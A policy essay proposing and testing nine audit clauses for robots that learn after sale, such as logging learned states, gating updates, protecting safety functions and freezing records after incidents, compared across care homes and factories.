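> **Clause 1.** Before sale, the manufacturer must list everything in the robot that experience can change, what each item learns from, how far it may change and which safety functions it can affect.

An auditor who doesn't know that the care robot keeps a score for its evening check won't look for it. To test the list, the auditor lets a robot learn from two weeks of recorded experience and compares every stored file before and after. The robot fails if an unlisted file has changed or a listed file has changed by more than its stated limit. The main burden is engineering time, because the manufacturer has to revise the list whenever new software adds something that learns.

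The list comes largely from *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, but the file comparison is new. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes two of the six sections in a Reward Report. One covers performance measures and ways the system could fail, and the other covers the outside groups the system deals with and how it stays accountable to them.

> Clause 2: Learned state. For each logged decision, the log must record the time and a fingerprint of the learned state that produced it. The log must also include decisions to skip a safety task.

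Some experimental robots already log their reasons. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stops when it detects a worker 1.5 metres away. The log records a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason, and that the robot would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. If such a robot kept learning, it might estimate the risk in the same scene at 0.1 a month later and drive on. An investigator would need the fingerprint to find out which version had made the estimate.

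A serial number identifies a robot but not what it had learned by a given day. The same is true of the unique identity that a platform opened in Beijing in June 2026 gives each humanoid robot from development to recycling, as described in Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

To test this clause, the auditor picks 100 log entries at random and asks for the learned state that matches each one. If all 100 exist, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all entries lack a match. The clause is hardest to meet for a robot that relies on another company's cloud model, because its manufacturer has to obtain version identifiers from that company. The version labels come from the published experiment with 96 robots, but the requirement to log skipped safety tasks is new.

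> Clause 3: Retention of learned states. The manufacturer must be able to restore any learned state that has controlled the robot, for as long as the effects of that learning can take to appear.

Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, want standards to require black boxes that record a robot's sensor input and, if possible, its reasoning "in the minutes preceding an adverse event". That would suit a collision but not a habit learned weeks earlier. A better rule adds up three periods:

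retention = time to learn the habit + time to notice it + time to report the harm

The care robot took 14 days to stop doing its evening check. The high-threshold CUSUM monitor for one home takes 204 days on average, and allowing twice that, 408 days, leaves room for slow cases. Adding a year for somebody to report the harm brings the total to 787 days, or just over two years. Keeping every nightly 40 MB adapter for that long would take about 31 GB. After that, the manufacturer could keep one state a month until legal claims expire, which would take less than 5 GB over ten years.

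The auditor tests the clause by picking dates at random. The manufacturer must restore the states from those dates within five working days, and replays must match the log at least as often as the manufacturer declared before sale.

The main drawback is privacy, since two years of learned states describe somebody's life at home. The clause could also conflict with rules on deletion. Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots on 2 December, including one on data recording. The one on ethics would require robots to delete stored data within set time limits. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that a robot's data would also have to be irreversibly destroyed when the robot is scrapped. Without an exception for open investigations, an owner could lawfully destroy the evidence of an accident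 by scrapping the robot. There is time to add one, because the ministry is still consulting on its plan to write these standards.

The retention formula is new, though it relies on published methods for restoring past states.

> Clause 4 (update testing): A new learned state may control the robot only after it passes a fixed set of probe tests, including tests of emergency situations. The manufacturer must keep the results.

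In an early proposal, *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) suggested that human auditors watch a robot in short stretches and mark each one as acceptable or not. The buyer would receive a sheet listing the share of acceptable stretches for each task. In the paper's illustration, one task scores 0.87 and another 0.52, so the buyer would know not to use the robot for the second. But the sheet would go out of date as an adaptive robot learned, and people can't watch the robot again after every nightly update. Bharadhwaj conceded that even during training nobody could supervise a robot for hours or days.

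Software can do much of the monitoring. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents an open-source system that reviews recordings of robots at work and links each new policy to its training data, its test results and the decision to release it or roll it back. On 500 recordings, it correctly classified tasks as successful or failed 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.0% agreement between human reviewers. But it let four of the 194 recordings that experts had rejected into the main training set, so people should still review the emergency probes.

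The auditor tests the gate by submitting an update that skips the evening check. The robot has to keep its old state and log the rejection. Checking updates takes computing time and delays each improvement for the user.

An outside auditor doesn't have to attend every update. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a certification scheme from Malta's technology regulator in which the first audit checks that the system works as its maker claims, and later audits use data from live operation to renew the certificate. Testing updates against fixed criteria is also established in change-control plans for medical devices, but submitting a deliberately spoiled update is new.

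> Clause 5: Protect safety functions. Nothing the robot learns may switch off a safety function or weaken it beyond a declared limit.

Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) point out in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* that many robot-control models that turn images and instructions directly into movements offer few ways to state or audit what a robot must not do. They propose combining learned components with explicit constraints that a computer can check.

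For the test, the auditor replaces the learned component with one that gives the worst possible commands. If it orders a factory arm carrying its heaviest part to swing at full speed towards a dummy, the arm must slow to its capped speed before reaching the dummy. If it orders a care robot to stay on its dock forever, the robot must still call someone once the permitted time has passed without a sign that its user is well.

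This clause requires the manufacturer to add hardware and subjects the user to some unwanted visits and false alarms. EU machinery law already limits learning that could make a machine hazardous, but extending that limit to a robot that fails to help is new.

> **Clause 6.** When anyone reports an injury or a near miss, the robot must stop learning and seal its learned state and logs before anyone updates, repairs or resets it.

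A person has to be able to trigger the freeze, because the robot on its dock had not detected that anything had happened. To test the freeze, the auditor reports a mock injury and then tries to retrain, update and reset the robot. The robot passes if the sealed copy's fingerprint stays the same. If robots share a policy, the company's server has to seal its copy too, but the rest of the fleet can keep working.

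The user may have to manage for weeks without a robot, or with one that no longer adapts. The recorder also needs upkeep, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* called for rules on how companies certify, fit and maintain recorders. Including near misses follows the draft black box standard by Winfield and colleagues. The EU's AI Act already restricts changes to a system during an investigation, but a duty to stop ordinary learning would be new.

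> Clause 7: Users must be able to see and reset what the robot has learned. The robot must describe changes in its behaviour in plain language, and a sealed copy of what it had learned before a reset must be kept for investigators.

Robots should preserve people's dignity, autonomy and self-determination, especially in care, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). The woman could hardly exercise self-determination over a habit she didn't know the robot had.

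*Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorder built for GARMI, a humanoid robot that assists in healthcare. The paper derives four technical requirements from interviews, fieldwork and legal and ethical analysis, and presents a tool that shows the robot's logs visually to people without technical training. A neural network has no readable list of habits to display, but the robot could instead report its probe results, for example that it used to check on a person at nine and has stopped.

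The auditor gives 20 people who resemble the intended users a robot with a planted habit. At least 16 must find the habit and undo it without help. The display costs money to design and test, and someone could reset a useful habit by mistake. GARMI's recorder is a published precedent for the display, but the sealed copy and the pass mark are new.

> Clause 8: Access to records. Before sale, the manufacturer states who may open which records, for what purpose and how soon. The log shows each time somebody opens a record.

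A care robot's user may reveal more to it than she realises. In a law review article, Blake (2020) describes care robots as "designed with the aim of winning patient trust and affection" and better able to record than any human. Naming the people who may open the records limits what they can do with what she tells the robot.

The auditor asks an authorised outside engineer to open and interpret the records within five working days, without the manufacturer's help. Someone without authorisation must fail at the same task. Meeting this requirement takes work to document the file formats and look after the keys.

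Existing security guidance already contains part of such a requirement. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement that logs record who approved a security-critical action. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. The new part would be a list of who must read the logs and by when.

> Clause 9: Before the robot is sold, investigators who don't know the cause of staged accidents must show that the records are sufficient by explaining the accidents using only the records that a customer's robot would keep.

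The test would be modelled on the exoskeleton accident that Winfield and colleagues staged, although that accident involved no learned behaviour. The auditor would plant ten causes, spread across the robot's weights, its memory, a manufacturer's update and its surroundings. The records would pass if investigators traced at least eight of the causes to the right source. Someone guessing at random among the four sources would manage that about once in 2,400 attempts.

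The exoskeleton case took two investigators a day, so ten similar cases would take about 20 person-days, plus the time the robot needs to learn the planted habits. The auditor has to vary the cases and keep them secret, or manufacturers will build records that suit only those ten. Staged investigations are a published method, but making one a condition of sale is new.

### How should the clauses differ between a home and a factory?

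Harm in a factory is usually sudden and visible. In January 1979, a robot that fetched parts from shelves killed a worker, Robert Williams, at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that the automated inventory system had a fault that day. For newer machines, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoid robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

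Harm in a home can develop slowly, and it can consist of something that doesn't happen, such as learning a skill. Fosch Villaronga, who writes on the regulation of healthcare robots, cites research suggesting that people who spend more time with technology spend less time learning the skills they need in life. The planned Chinese ethics standard would forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. Existing machinery law deals mainly with physical safety, and *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* argues that this is a necessary minimum but doesn't regulate robots comprehensively.

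Evidence also accumulates much faster from an industrial arm than from a care robot. An arm that makes two picks a minute for 16 hours completes 1,920 picks a day, so the monitor that takes 204 days in a home would detect a doubled rate of failed picks in about a day. If the crew's habits take three months to shape the arm's behaviour and workers have a year to report an injury, the formula gives a retention period of about 15 months.

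| | Care robot | Industrial robot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | one frail person, carers and visitors | workers, cleaners and maintenance staff |
| What harm looks like | missed emergencies, dependence, lost skills | impact, crushing, trapped hands |
| How much it learns | little today, but potentially from one person over years | little in most robots today, but potentially from a crew within days |
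| Who can supervise | often nobody in the room, with a relative or care agency at a distance | a trained supervisor on each shift |
| Retention | about two years of nightly states, then one a month | about 15 months of every state that has controlled the arm |
| Privacy | health, sleep, visitors, confused moments | working speed, breaks, mistakes |

The factory should put most of its effort into the worst-command test, because a single blow from an industrial robot can kill. A care robot in a home needs a longer history and a relative or agency to receive the warnings.

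The clauses handle dependence worst of all the harms. A probe test can show that the robot fetches every drink, but not that its user has lost the strength to walk to the kitchen. The robot could track how often the user gets up, but that would mean recording more of the user's life, and a yearly visit from a physiotherapist might reveal the loss of strength with less intrusion.

### Matching the duties to the kind of learning

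It makes more sense to set audit duties for each item on the manufacturer's declaration than for the whole robot. The duties would depend on whether an auditor can read the item and whether it can affect a safety function. Remembering where the towels go, for example, shouldn't require nightly snapshots and ten staged accidents. Perlo and colleagues propose certification that varies with risk, so that a children's toy and a self-driving limousine would face different tests. Risk tiers for whole products are too coarse here, because one robot may store a harmless preference and retrain its fall detector on the same night.

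| What changes | History to keep | Test at each change | Staged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable preference with no effect on safety functions | dated list of values | none | none |
| Readable preference that can affect a safety function | dated values and the events behind them | check against the declared limit | one |
| Text memory that a language model reads | every note added, changed or deleted, and the model's version | emergency probes | three |
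| Trained weights or adapters | every state that has controlled the robot, and a list of what it learned from | full probe set | ten |

The duties to declare changes, protect safety functions, freeze after an incident and control access apply in every row. Text memories need probes even though people can read them, because memories from harmless tasks made the simulated household agents less safe.

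The file comparison makes it difficult for a manufacturer to label everything a preference, since an auditor can easily see whether two weeks of experience changed one number or 20 million. The scale also gives companies a reason to choose simple designs, because storing what a robot learns as a few bounded settings leaves much less to keep and test than retraining a network for the same purpose.

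### The dismissed check under these clauses

A manufacturer that followed every clause couldn't have sold the care robot as it was, because the evening check would have failed the worst-command test. Suppose instead that the law had required all the records, including nightly probe results, but had allowed a preference to switch off the check. The woman would still have lain on the floor until morning. Her daughter's engineer could then have answered these questions:

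| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot do at nine that evening? | decision log | it skipped the check because its score was 0.18 |
| Does the robot in the flat today behave the same way? | restored state from that morning | no, the restored copy skips the check and today's robot makes it |
| When did the visits stop? | nightly probe results | after the fourteenth dismissal, three weeks before the fall |
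| What taught the robot to stop? | list of learning events | a wave on each of fourteen evenings |
| Who made that possible? | declaration of what can change | the manufacturer, which counted a wave against the check and set the cut-off at 0.2 |
| Did anyone see a warning? | access log | the name of anyone who opened the probe results, and when |

The score is a readable preference that can affect a safety function, so meeting the audit requirement would take only a list of values and events, some log entries and one short test each night.

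Nobody could tell from the records what she meant by waving, whether she heard the question after her daughter turned down the robot's voice, or whether she left her alarm pendant in a drawer because she trusted the robot. If the robot mistook a stretch for a wave, the log would contain a dismissal that never happened, and only a camera recording could correct it. The engineer could show that a working check would have found her that evening, but a doctor would have to judge how much less she would have suffered.

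### Objections to mandatory audits

The requirement would cost small manufacturers the most per robot. Storage is cheap, but the tests and staged accidents cost about the same however many robots a company sells. If they came to €100,000, a company that sold 10,000 robots would pay €10 for each, and one that sold 50 would pay €2,000. Companies could reduce the difference by sharing probe tests and using free tools such as *RoboLineage* and the draft black box standard. A small company can also avoid most of the cost by selling a robot whose weights don't change. A general exemption for small companies would be hard to justify if their robots retrain their own fall detectors, because a missed fall is as dangerous whoever made the robot.

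Market pressure might not remove the need for a legal duty to keep records. Perlo and colleagues accept that manufacturers could compete on safety, as Apple has on privacy, but expect the rush to sell robots to work against this. Buyers could reward good records only if they could see them, and most would not find out which records a manufacturer had failed to keep until after an accident.

An audit requirement might also produce paperwork without making robots safer. Nobody seems to have shown that robots with better records injure fewer people. A log has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and *Agentic process evidence* notes that the EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. The contributors who answered Foalem and colleagues approved of far more logging than they carried out, so if a rule only required companies to describe their intentions, the companies would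 probably describe better practices than they follow.

This objection is strong against the clauses on history and access, which help mainly after someone has been hurt. It is much weaker against the protected safety functions and the update gate, which can prevent an injury and which an auditor tests by trying to make the robot fail. A regulator that can introduce only part of the draft should start with those two and the freeze after an incident, which needs little more than storage and a button.

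Rules about robots also go out of date quickly. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Perlo and colleagues suggest that industry groups help write standards, because international bodies may be too slow. The draft clauses name results instead of methods so that they stay relevant for longer. "Everything that experience can change" will still make sense if robots stop using adapters, unlike a rule about adapters. A regulator could put numbers such as retention periods and pass marks in an annex and review them every two years.

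General wording is open to dispute, as the disagreement over "self-evolving behaviour" shows, and companies would argue about what counts as a safety function. Waiting for the technology to settle also has risks. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) predicts that without a standard, the first broad requirement for audit trails will probably come after an accident, and engineers will then have to fit it to systems already in use. A manufacturer can add a new probe test to an old robot, but it can't recover a learned state that nobody saved.
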